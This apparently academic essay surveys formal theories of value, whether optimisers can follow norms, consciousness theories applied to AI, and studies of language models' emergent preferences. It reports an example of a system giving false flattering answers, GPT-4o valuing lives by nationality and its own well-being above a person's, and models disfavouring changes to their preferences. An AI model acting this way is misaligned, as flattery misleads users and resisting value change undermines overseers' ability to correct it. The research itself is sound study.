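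The philosopher Robert Hartman tried to define goodness by counting properties. In *The Structure of Value* (1967), he held that a thing is good if it has all the properties that its concept includes, so a good chair has every property that belongs to being a chair. He gave finite sets of properties to concepts such as the geometrical circle, countably infinite sets to everyday things, and a larger infinity to individual people, and concluded that people have a higher kind of value than chairs. The main criticism is that a thing can fit its concept without being worth wanting. A poison with every property of a poison is a good poison by this definition, but we may have every reason not to want it. Another problem is that a countably infinite set has as many members after we remove every second one, so a chair that lost half its properties in this way would still be as good as before.

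### Norms about what to want

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, by June Ku, proposes a way to find out which standards are a person's own. The proposal is a computer program that nobody could ever run, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku wrote it to show that "what this person values" has an exact definition.

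The program first matches each brain with a decision algorithm, which describes it in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of nerve cells. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* lists three criteria for the match. The algorithm must have the same structure as the brain's causal processes, summarise the person's behaviour as compactly as possible, and be as charitable as possible, which roughly means portraying the person as reasonable.

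The program then works out what Ku calls the brain's rational utility function. According to *New MetaEthical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, this is the function the brain would reach by making better higher-order decisions while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". Higher-order decisions are about what to value or how to decide, and higher-order utilities measure how good they are.

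Suppose the smoker's present utilities are 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. His algorithm also contains norms that score the utility functions he might have. A function that ranks abstaining first scores 5, and one that ranks smoking first scores 2. The best higher-order decision is to value abstaining, so he rationally values abstaining and fails by his own standard when he smokes. Ku accepts that on this view conscious desires count for little unless they meet the standards that people implicitly appeal to.

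This account can use more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann allowed their observer, because two men who behave identically may have different brain processes. It still needs the kind of assumption they said was unavoidable, and the criterion of charity supplies it. If we instead chose the interpretation that made a man most perverse, we might conclude that his deepest norm was to smoke and that he constantly misapplied it.

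The account also depends on what counts as a "distortion". An online commenter asked how anyone could measure a distortion of value without already knowing the values. Another asked about people whose social position makes them want to keep further reflection from changing their moral views. Ku answers that status games are one cause of people's opinions among many, and that the theory follows only the paths of correct reasoning. This avoids circularity if the person's own norms determine what correct reasoning is, but if the theorist determines it, part of the standard comes from outside.

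An older objection to accounts of this sort is that a desire about desires is just another desire, with no special authority. Gary Watson raised it against Harry Frankfurt, who had argued in 1971 that the capacity to want to have certain desires distinguishes persons. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. If Huck's higher-order norms are the ones his town taught him, Ku's program might classify his kindness as the lapse. Ku could reply that Huck's norms of reasoning would lead him to reject the town's morality once he thought it through. That may be right, but it depends on facts about Huck's mind, and we approve of what he did without knowing them.

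### Can an optimiser respond to a norm?

Someone who keeps a promise doesn't usually treat it as one advantage to weigh against others. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues from such observations that a system that only optimises cannot respond to norms. To do so, it would need incommensurability, the capacity to treat some boundaries as fixed constraints that no benefit can outweigh. It would also need "apophatic responsiveness", a mechanism that stops the system when it is about to cross a boundary, without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. Sarma concludes that an optimiser can have neither, because it scores every option on one scale and always takes the highest-scoring one.

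In Sarma's example, a system gets 100 points for accuracy and 10 for pleasing the user. It will give up accuracy as soon as doing so brings 101 more points of satisfaction:

| Answer | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| False and flattering | 0 | 111 | 111 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on adding the two scores. Constrained optimisation, a long-established method, doesn't require this. We first discard every answer that breaks the constraint, then choose the most satisfying of those that remain. If the constraint is that an answer must be true, we discard a flattering but false answer however many points it would earn.

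Sarma objects that a filter of this kind is external management, which confirms that the optimiser can't govern itself, and that it only blocks violations someone has listed. The objection about listed violations is a good one, because a rule against asserting falsehoods is no use to a system that can't recognise a falsehood, and norms apply to situations nobody has foreseen. But this is a problem about judgement, not about having a single scale. The objection about external management depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs, and says that a real agent's alarm must be an integrated part of the agent. Engineers can build the circuit into the same machine, so Sarma needs to explain what integration requires beyond location.

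A lexicographic order also avoids trading accuracy for satisfaction. It ranks answers by accuracy and uses satisfaction only to break ties, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Such an order violates the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If accuracy can take any value in a range, no assignment of real numbers to answers can represent the order. Each level of accuracy would need its own separate interval of utilities, and each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more levels than fractions. Sarma is therefore right that some priorities don't fit on one scale. A system can still optimise by them, since a program can sort a finite list of answers by accuracy and then by satisfaction.

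Sarma replies that in practice a system must stop improving accuracy at some point to attend to satisfaction, and that where it stops shows when accuracy becomes tradeable. That is true of a system that aims for 95 per cent accuracy and then tries to please. But the system trades only the accuracy above 95 per cent and, as with a boundary, won't go below that level for any amount of satisfaction.

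Incomplete preferences form a partial order. A system with such preferences can reject any option that is worse than another in every respect and still have several left. Sarma thinks that picking one of them reveals a hidden rate of exchange. It may, if the system's choices follow a stable pattern. A system that tosses a coin, or stops and asks someone, has no such rate.

Risk causes more trouble for all these methods than Sarma's example does. If flattery can earn at most 50 points, a weight of 100 on accuracy stops the system from giving any answer that is certain to be false. But an answer with a 0.3 chance of being false loses only 30 points on average, so the system will give it to gain 40. A strict lexicographic order has the opposite problem, because the system will give up any amount of satisfaction to reduce the risk of error by one in a billion. A limit on acceptable risk avoids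 both results, but someone has to set the limit. People who hold absolute principles face the same difficulty with the small risks of driving a car.

An optimiser can also be designed to stop. If a designer includes "do nothing" among the options and every other option breaks a constraint, it is the only one left. Sarma imagines an autopilot that gets contradictory readings in a storm and carries on, while a human pilot would feel alarm and override it. But on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot switched itself off. This doesn't make the autopilot a moral agent, so a categorical halt isn't enough to show that a system responds to norms.

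Sarma limits the thesis to systems in which maximizing an objective determines every change of state, and treats language models as the main example because engineers train them with a single numerical reward. But a training process that maximizes a number can produce a system that does not itself maximize one. Sarma exempts human beings on these grounds, since natural selection favoured whatever increased reproduction, yet produced people who follow other rules and can override their impulses. So we would have to examine a trained language model to rule out that its training had a similar result.

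A narrower but still useful claim survives. If a system adds up all its values and the possible gains have no limit, it will cross any boundary for a large enough gain. Penalising violations more heavily only raises the gain required. And a system that has a boundary, however it was produced, doesn't necessarily treat crossing it as *wrong*. Neither the prisoner nor a vending machine with an empty tray will produce a certain result, however much anyone offers, but only the prisoner thinks she has a reason not to.

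### From a formula to a reason

Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Formal accounts of value are open to the same objection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out a theory on which the answer to "What is right?" is the output of a logical function that extends our present way of making decisions, for instance to what we would decide if we knew more. Suppose we could calculate this function, and its output was that a man should give away a tenth of his income. He could confirm that the calculation was correct and still ask why he should give the money away.

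Adding another formula, "do whatever the function says", wouldn't help, because the same question would arise about that formula. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in logic in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Each time Achilles writes down the rule that leads from the premises to the conclusion, the tortoise accepts the rule as another premise but still won't draw the conclusion.

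Carroll's story also suggests an answer to the objection. Readers take it to show that a reasoner has to follow some rules and can't merely have them on a list, not that logic is useless or its rules are false. A norm in plain English has the same limitation as a norm in symbols. So a formula that can't supply a reason hasn't necessarily stated the wrong norm.

A defender of Ku can go further, because the function in Ku's account starts from the man's own standards. If he accepts those standards, he already has a reason to give the money away, and he can learn this from the calculation. If he sincerely rejects them, either the program has identified his standards incorrectly or he has changed his mind, and the output gives him no reason to give the money away in either case.

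## Whether structure can capture felt value

The man with the tremor minds spilling his water partly because thirst is unpleasant. Some philosophers think nothing can matter to a system without feelings. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked, whereas a stone has no interests because it can't suffer. On this view, a system can have an objective of its own only if some of its experiences have *valence*, meaning that they feel good or bad. David Chalmers doubts that valence is necessary. He imagines conscious beings who see, think and pursue science but never feel pleasure or pain, and he thinks it would be wrong to kill one for our convenience. Both philosophers think some kind of experience matters, and utility functions, rewards and measures of viability don't represent experience.

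### Experience as a cause–effect structure

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, is the most explicit attempt to describe experience mathematically. It starts from experience and works back to the physical world. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, identify five properties that they think every experience must have, and translate each into a requirement on whatever physical system has the experience:

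| Every experience is | So the system must |
|---|---|
| For the one who has it | Affect itself |
| Specific | Pick out a particular cause and effect within itself |
| A single whole | Lose something however we divide it |
| Definite | Have one border, where this loss is greatest |
| Structured | Have parts whose causes and effects overlap |

According to the theory, an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of a system that meets all five requirements. The form of the structure determines what the experience is like, and its total, Φ (capital phi), determines how much experience there is.

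Two switches are enough to show the calculation. At each step, each switch takes the other's previous position. If A is on and B is off now, then A was off and B was on one step ago, and they will be in those positions again at the next step.

We start with how far the present state determines the next one. Let *p* be the probability of the next state given the present one, and *q* its probability if all four present states are equally likely. Then

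intrinsic information = *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) = 1 × log₂(1/0.25) = 2.

The same calculation for the previous state also gives 2.

Next, we cut connections between the switches by replacing each cut signal with a coin toss. If we cut only the connection from B to A, the probability of the next state falls from 1 to 0.5, a loss of log₂(1/0.5) = 1. If we cut both connections, it falls to 0.25, a loss of 2. The theory uses the cut with the smallest loss per connection. Here both cuts lose 1 per connection, and in a tie the theory uses the larger total loss, so the pair's integrated information, *φ*, is 2. Neither switch affects itself, so each has a *φ* of 0 alone, and the border therefore goes around the pair.

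Finally, we add up the structure inside the border. A's on state has a cause (B was on) and an effect (B will be on), which contributes 1. The cause and effect both concern the same switch in the same position, and this overlap contributes another 1. B's off state contributes 2 in the same way. The two switches together add nothing more, so Φ is 4. On this theory, the pair therefore has a minimal experience.

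The theory compares every set of parts, every timescale and every level of detail, and takes whichever gives the highest *φ*, so no observer chooses the border. This would settle many disputes about where a system ends, if anyone could do the calculation. But Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, report that nobody has done it for any real physical system. They also argue that the calculation has no definite answer for a brain, because under some of the descriptions the theory has to compare, the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one, and the formulas don't cover that case.

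### Why a simulation would not count

Suppose we rewire the switches so that B still copies A, but A takes its position from something outside the pair. Cutting the connection from B to A now changes nothing, so *φ* is 0 and the pair is no longer a single entity. The same is true of any system in which signals travel only forwards.

Albantakis and colleagues use this result to separate experience from behaviour. They describe three tollbooth circuits, each with three units, that open a gate after eight coins. All three go through an equivalent sequence of eight internal states, and a driver could not tell which one was running the gate. Yet the first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. The third has a *φ* of 0 and breaks up into two smaller systems, because one of its units influences the other two but they don't influence it.

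Ordinary computers are like the third circuit. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) reports an example from Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. Four logic gates form a single system with a *φ* above 0. A simple computer of 117 gates can simulate them exactly, but the computer as a whole has a *φ* of 0. Its small parts have trivial structures unrelated to that of the four gates. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch think the same would be true of a computer running a flawless simulation of a human brain.

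*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) points out that, on this view, even a silicon brain would count as conscious if its parts physically influenced one another much as neurons do. The software a computer runs makes no difference, because it doesn't change how the gates are wired. Functionalists disagree, and would say that a simulation that does everything the brain does has whatever mental states the brain has.

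### Testing the theory

*The unfolding argument*, a 2019 paper by Adrien Doerig and colleagues, uses the tollbooth result to argue against Tononi's theory. Suppose a woman sees a red light and says so. Researchers learn about her experience from what she says and does. In principle, a network whose signals travel only forwards could give all the same responses, including "I see red". The theory implies that she has an experience and the network has none, but no report or other behaviour could reveal the difference. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or beyond what science can test.

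Defenders accept that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness. We have good reason to trust most people's reports, so researchers can test a theory on people and then extend it to other systems. This approach is reasonable, but researchers would have no independent way to check the theory in those systems. Even if it fits every human brain, a functionalist can still say that it explains how brains produce consciousness and not what consciousness is.

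Some human evidence is encouraging for integrated information theory. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, the electrical response is less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking people, as the theory leads us to expect. Doctors have used this measure of variation to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues compare it to national income as an indicator of living standards. The measure is useful, but it doesn't approximate Φ, and other theories also predict the result.

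In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested integrated information theory against its best-known rival, global workspace theory. Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech, memory and reasoning. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data.

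The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for occasional targets. Of the participants, 120 lay in a brain scanner, 102 sat under magnetic sensors, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what someone sees | Mainly at the back | Also at the front | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the front carried little or no information about which way a face was turned |
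| What happens while the image lasts | The back stays active throughout | The front responds at the start and again at the end | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 at the front showed the predicted pattern |
| How areas communicate | Sustained synchrony within the back | Brief synchrony between front and back | The planned measure supported neither; an exploratory one found brief links to the front |

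Ferrante and colleagues think the lack of synchrony at the back of the brain is the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the lack of a response when an image disappears is the most serious challenge to global neuronal workspace theory. They declined to name a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests planned in monkeys and mice.

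These results bear on where consciousness arises in the brain, and only indirectly on the mathematics. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the core of either theory is hard to test, and that a theorist could respond by changing the proposed brain areas while keeping the core. The experiment also did not test valence, since people can see a picture of a letter without enjoying or disliking it.

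### A workspace in a language model

A computer could have a global workspace whatever its wiring, as long as its program makes information available in the right way. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that such models have a global workspace.

MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method that measures how a pattern of activity inside a model affects the model's later output, on average, across many contexts. This identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers who developed the method call the resulting set of patterns the J-space and report that it has all five properties they associate with a workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026)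 compares the J-space with the thoughts people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the processes that keep the body upright.

The lens picks out patterns that affect the model's words, so it's unsurprising that the model can report them. Finding that the same patterns also serve reasoning and control is more informative. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including one by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they disclose that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. That probably improved the report, though it makes their commentary less independent.

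The result doesn't show that the model feels anything, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out that it doesn't show the opposite either. Someone who accepts the workspace theory could count it as evidence of consciousness, while someone who accepts Tononi's would examine the chips and not the program. Neither theory yet explains valence. A workspace can broadcast "the appointment is at three" and "my tooth hurts" in the same way, so broadcasting doesn't explain why the second is bad. Albantakis and colleagues leave mood out of their five properties because they can conceive of experiences without it, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that Tononi's theory could account for the capacity to suffer.

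### Formulas for feeling good

Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed a formula for valence in 2013, based on Friston's free energy, which is roughly how improbable a creature's sensations are under its model plus the error in its beliefs. In their account, valence is the rate at which free energy falls:

valence = (free energy before − free energy now) / time.

If free energy goes from 6 to 4 to 3 in equal steps of time, the creature feels good at both steps, but twice as good at the first. This account has the same form as the theory that reward is a fall in drive. Joffily and Coricelli supported their account with simulations in which valence adjusted how fast an agent learned, which helped it cope with unexpected changes.

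A 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and colleagues provides indirect evidence from people. Participants in a gambling task reported how happy they were from moment to moment. Their answers depended on their recent expectations and how far results had differed from them, not on their total winnings. This suggests that changes matter to mood, although the researchers measured money, not free energy.

The main objection is that the formula misses feelings that don't change. If a man's toothache keeps his free energy constant for a week, the formula gives a valence of zero after the first moment, even though his tooth still hurts. A defender could add a term for the level of free energy as well as its rate of change. That would cover the toothache, but valence would no longer be the rate at which free energy falls.

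Casper Hesp and colleagues proposed in 2021 that valence tracks changes in an agent's confidence in its own way of acting. Put simply, an agent has several possible plans, each with an expected free energy, and lower is better. When it observes something new, it revises how likely it is to follow each plan, and

valence = average expected free energy before revising − average after revising.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to a plan that scores 1 and 0.3 to a plan that scores 3, where lower scores are better. The average score is 1.6. If an observation moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average falls to 1.2 and the valence is +0.4. If the observation moves them to 0.5 each, the average rises to 2 and the valence is −0.4.

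Hesp and colleagues tested this on a simulated rat in a maze with food in one arm and a shock in the other. When they moved the food, the rat's confidence fell and its modelled mood turned negative, then recovered as it learned the new arrangement. The simulation shows that a system could use such a signal to detect that its habits no longer work, but not that the signal feels like anything, because nobody supposes that the simulated rat feels it.

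Confidence and feeling also seem to vary independently in ordinary life. A woman with a migraine may know that she should lie down in a dark room, and remain just as sure of it as the pain gets worse. A warm bath is pleasant even if it doesn't change her plans. The formula is more plausible for moods such as hope and discouragement than for bodily pleasures and pains.

In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Johnson assumes, as Tononi does, that every experience corresponds exactly to some mathematical object. He suggests that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. We can measure a shape's symmetry by counting the turns and flips that leave it looking the same. A square has eight and a non-square rectangle has four, including the option of not moving it.

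The evidence that structure can capture felt value is mostly suggestive. For example, notes whose frequencies are in simple ratios tend to sound pleasant together. Johnson's associates have proposed looking for similar harmony in brain scans, but no one can test the claim directly without first finding the mathematical object for an actual experience.

The main objection is that a very symmetrical experience can be dull. Under Tononi's theory, an idle grid of logic gates has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid gets bigger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented this as an absurd consequence. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience only an empty space in which nothing ever changed. But that experience would presumably be very symmetrical, so on Johnson's proposal it should also be very pleasant. Johnson could say that he means a different kind of symmetry,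 but he would then have to specify which kind before anyone looked at the results.

### Newman's objection

Even a formula that predicted people's feelings perfectly might leave out how the feelings feel. The mathematician Max Newman published a version of this worry in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Applied to experience, the argument runs as follows:

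1. A purely mathematical description of an experience states that there are some items, and relations between them with a certain structure.
2. In mathematics, a relation between two items is just a set of pairs.
3. In any collection of the right size, we can find sets of pairs with the required structure.
4. The description is therefore true of any collection of that size, and tells us only how many items there are.
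5. There is more to how an experience feels than a number of items.
6. A purely mathematical description therefore leaves out how it feels.

Suppose a man finds toothache worse than boredom, and boredom worse than a warm bath. The structure of these preferences is three items in order. Three spoons on a table can be given the same structure by listing the pairs (first, second), (second, third) and (first, third). Spoons have no feelings, so the ordering alone doesn't capture felt value. Newman raised a similar objection to Russell's structural account of physics, and Russell conceded it in a letter to him.

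Structuralists, who think that structure can capture experience, usually reply that they mean relations that really hold, such as causing or resembling, and not arbitrary lists of pairs. This is a good defense of Tononi's theory. Each of the two switches moves the other, as we can check by flipping one, whereas listing two spoons as a pair won't make one move the other. Newman anticipated this reply and objected that it requires us to know something besides structure, namely which relations are real. He was right, but a theory of consciousness can accept that addition, because "these parts affect one another in this pattern" is a substantial claim even if "affect" isn't purely mathematical.

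Structure explains a good deal about the experience of space. Barrett and colleagues describe how groups of neighbouring units in a connected grid overlap just as regions of the visual field do. Someone who knows this pattern knows much of what there is to know about how a visual field seems spread out. If all experience were like this, Newman's objection would lose most of its force.

Pain is a harder case. Suppose we rate a man's feelings from −3 for agony to +3 for bliss, and record only how far apart they are. Reversing the scale leaves every distance the same, so the distances don't determine which end is agony. We can add that he avoids the feelings at one end and seeks those at the other. But he could be seeking what feels bad and avoiding what feels good. The two reversals would cancel out and leave his behaviour unchanged, which is also why a loving mother and a perverse one could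 fit the same behaviour.

A structuralist can answer that the second reversal only changes the notation. On this view, if a state makes a man wince, ruins his concentration and sends him to the dentist, it is pain, and there is nothing more to pain than that. Opponents say there is also the way pain feels, which the man knows about because his tooth hurts. Both sides can accept every equation about his brain, so another equation of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

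### Thoughts in place of outcomes

Gordon Worley, who writes on AI safety, tried to build experience into a formal theory of value from the beginning. He wanted to state the alignment problem exactly, which is how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In his first version, which uses utility functions, a machine is aligned with a person if, whenever *x* has no higher utility than *y* for her, the same is true for the machine.

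He wanted this formula to let the machine have preferences where the person has none, but it requires the machine's utilities for *x* and *y* to be equal whenever the person's are. It also counts a machine that is indifferent to everything as aligned with everyone.

Worley gives up utility functions for another reason, which is that people's preferences are too inconsistent to have them. He also denies that a person and a machine choose from the same set of options, since each has only its own experience of the options. He therefore replaces options with *noemata*, the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term for the objects of experience, which Worley describes as thoughts. Each party has a rough ranking of its own thoughts and a model of the other's ranking. His final condition is that each party's ranking must follow its model of the other's. Applied to the person, this condition excludes the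 indifferent machine if her model of it is accurate.

The vocabulary depends heavily on intentionality, since a noema is what an experience is about and the machine's model of the person consists of thoughts about her thoughts. But the condition itself uses only the rankings. If we replaced every thought with a numbered card and kept the order, the condition would hold in exactly the same cases, and nothing in it would make one card about the person and another about the weather. Worley also assumes that any AI worthy of the name will be conscious, and that every thought has a purpose and is therefore a value. His formalism thus takes for granted that the machine has experiences and that things matter to it.

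## Values in language models that nobody wrote down

Researchers can study what a language model chooses without knowing whether it feels anything. Engineers choose how to train the model, but nobody decides whether it should prefer getting a pet parrot over getting a law that lets AI systems own property. If its choices between such outcomes still follow a pattern, no designer or user chose that pattern, so it isn't an assigned objective in the usual sense. The pattern could be the model's own objective, or a by-product of training that is nobody's objective.

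### Choices between five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such patterns in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, showed each model two of them at a time, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on the most informative ones. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

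They then fitted a random utility model, which treats an outcome's utility as a number that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*x − *μ*y) / √(*σ*x² + *σ*y²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 0.8 and the property law 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. If both variances were 2, the probability would fall to Φ(0.3), or about 0.62.

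Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their choices fitted the utilities better. They were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

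The gap between two fitted means depends on how reliably the model chooses one outcome over the other, which may not match how much better it rates that outcome. Someone may choose £2 over £1 just as reliably as £1,000 over £1. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, a lottery's fitted utility came closer to the average utility of its prizes. This was true even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the possible candidates. Unconnected likes and dislikes would be unlikely to combine this way, so this result is better evidence of a system of preferences than consistency alone.

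The researchers found a similar relation between means and ends. As models got larger, the utility of a situation more closely matched the utility of its likely outcomes, but the match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

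Some of the preferences were unwelcome. To compare lives saved in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the formula

utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b*.

If *a* is 1 for both of two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first is worth *N* lives in the second when ln *N* = 2.3, so *N* is about 10. In the study, the choices of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, implied roughly this rate, giving up ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

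The researchers also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to rank severe reversals below mild ones. A preference about keeping one's preferences is closer to what people mean by caring about something, although the researchers note that the result doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

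### Newer models and different questions

Newer models also make choices that a utility function can mostly predict. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios ten times, for a total of 102,960 comparisons. Its choices were 99.78 per cent transitive, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79 per cent of them. Some of the comparisons were probably easy, because a third of the scenarios deliberately contradicted a principle of good teaching. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models, which correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

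Critics mostly accept that the fitted utilities predict answers to this kind of question, but they doubt that the same preferences hold when the question changes. Language models often favour an option because of its position. If a model answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, averaging over the two orders rates the outcomes as equally good. Autenrieth says that Mazeika and colleagues think such effects mostly show that the model is indifferent.

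Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided averaging. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. Each model judged six sets of stories, ranging from severe to mild, in two orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these, the model's more frequent answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 did when the researchers required the model to put at least 90% probability on the higher-ranked option. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of stories, Grok's choices ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from the bottom in the other.

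When Wasson and colleagues averaged everything, four of the five models appeared to have a neat moral ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. An invented example shows how averaging can do this:

| Probability of judging | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty worse than betrayal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Betrayal worse than sacrilege | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
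| Sacrilege worse than cruelty | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The choices form a cycle in each order, but averaging the two orders ranks cruelty above betrayal and betrayal above sacrilege. Wasson and colleagues call such a ranking an artefact of averaging. However, a system that had the ranking in the last column and a steady bias of 0.25 towards whichever option came first would produce exactly these numbers. In that case, averaging would remove the bias and reveal the ranking.

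This defence doesn't justify averaging over the six sets of stories, because a model could reasonably judge a mild betrayal differently from a serious one. For three models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The experiment also used each model's first word, with no reasoning before it, so it doesn't show how the models would judge after reasoning.

Other studies find that the type of change matters. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), rewording the prompt usually made no difference, but reordering the options substantially changed all six models' choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that different wordings changed scores on a values questionnaire by about 9 per cent, but changed decisions in concrete situations by only 2 or 3 per cent. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much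 money a user should get to compensate for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes up to a hundredfold.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Some models put drinking habits ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when they couldn't. Swapping the patients' positions changed individual choices without clearly changing these priorities. A model can therefore have stable general priorities even if many of its individual choices are unstable. This may help reconcile these results with *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which claims to find a "crystallized value core" in advanced models.

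Some of the variation may also be error rather than a change of preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and errors together, using a rule under which the model is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses at random. This rule suits a noisy chooser, but it assumes that errors take this form. As with the man who lights a cigarette, different assumptions about mistakes can lead to different conclusions about what someone wants.

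### Writing for someone else

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same question in five versions. In four of them, the researchers told the models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between two options to complete it. In the fifth, the researchers asked the question without that setup. The models could reason briefly before answering.

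Across 50 outcomes, the broad order between categories stayed much the same, but the order within categories often changed. Exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median, but they are very sensitive to small changes in utility. In the earlier calculation, increasing the gap in *b* from 2.3 to 3.2 would change the rate from 10 lives to about 25. The rate is therefore a poor summary of a model's values even when the general ranking is fairly reliable.

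In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on matters such as beauty, culture and life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences between settings in 33 of 60 comparisons, while the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had them in 15. This may be compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because a capable model could be very consistent within each setting and also better at adapting to it.

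A shift in a model's answers is not necessarily a change in its values, since a person who writes a script for someone else also chooses what suits the script without changing her own preferences. But this comparison assumes that we know which answers are the model's own. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question produced a distinct set of judgements, not an average of the others. The bare question may just be one more setting, in which the model gives the answers that suit an AI assistant taking a test.

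Another reason for caution is that a utility function recovered from a model's answers could describe a character the model is portraying. To compare the models' politics with those of real politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages, and obtained a set of utilities for each. The network doesn't have all these people's values, and the numbers alone don't distinguish a character's values from the model's own.

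### Preferences as incentives

People usually work harder when their success would lead to an outcome they care about. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this is true of language models. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations, and told it that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models compared the results without knowing which version had produced each one.

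| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the version named first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

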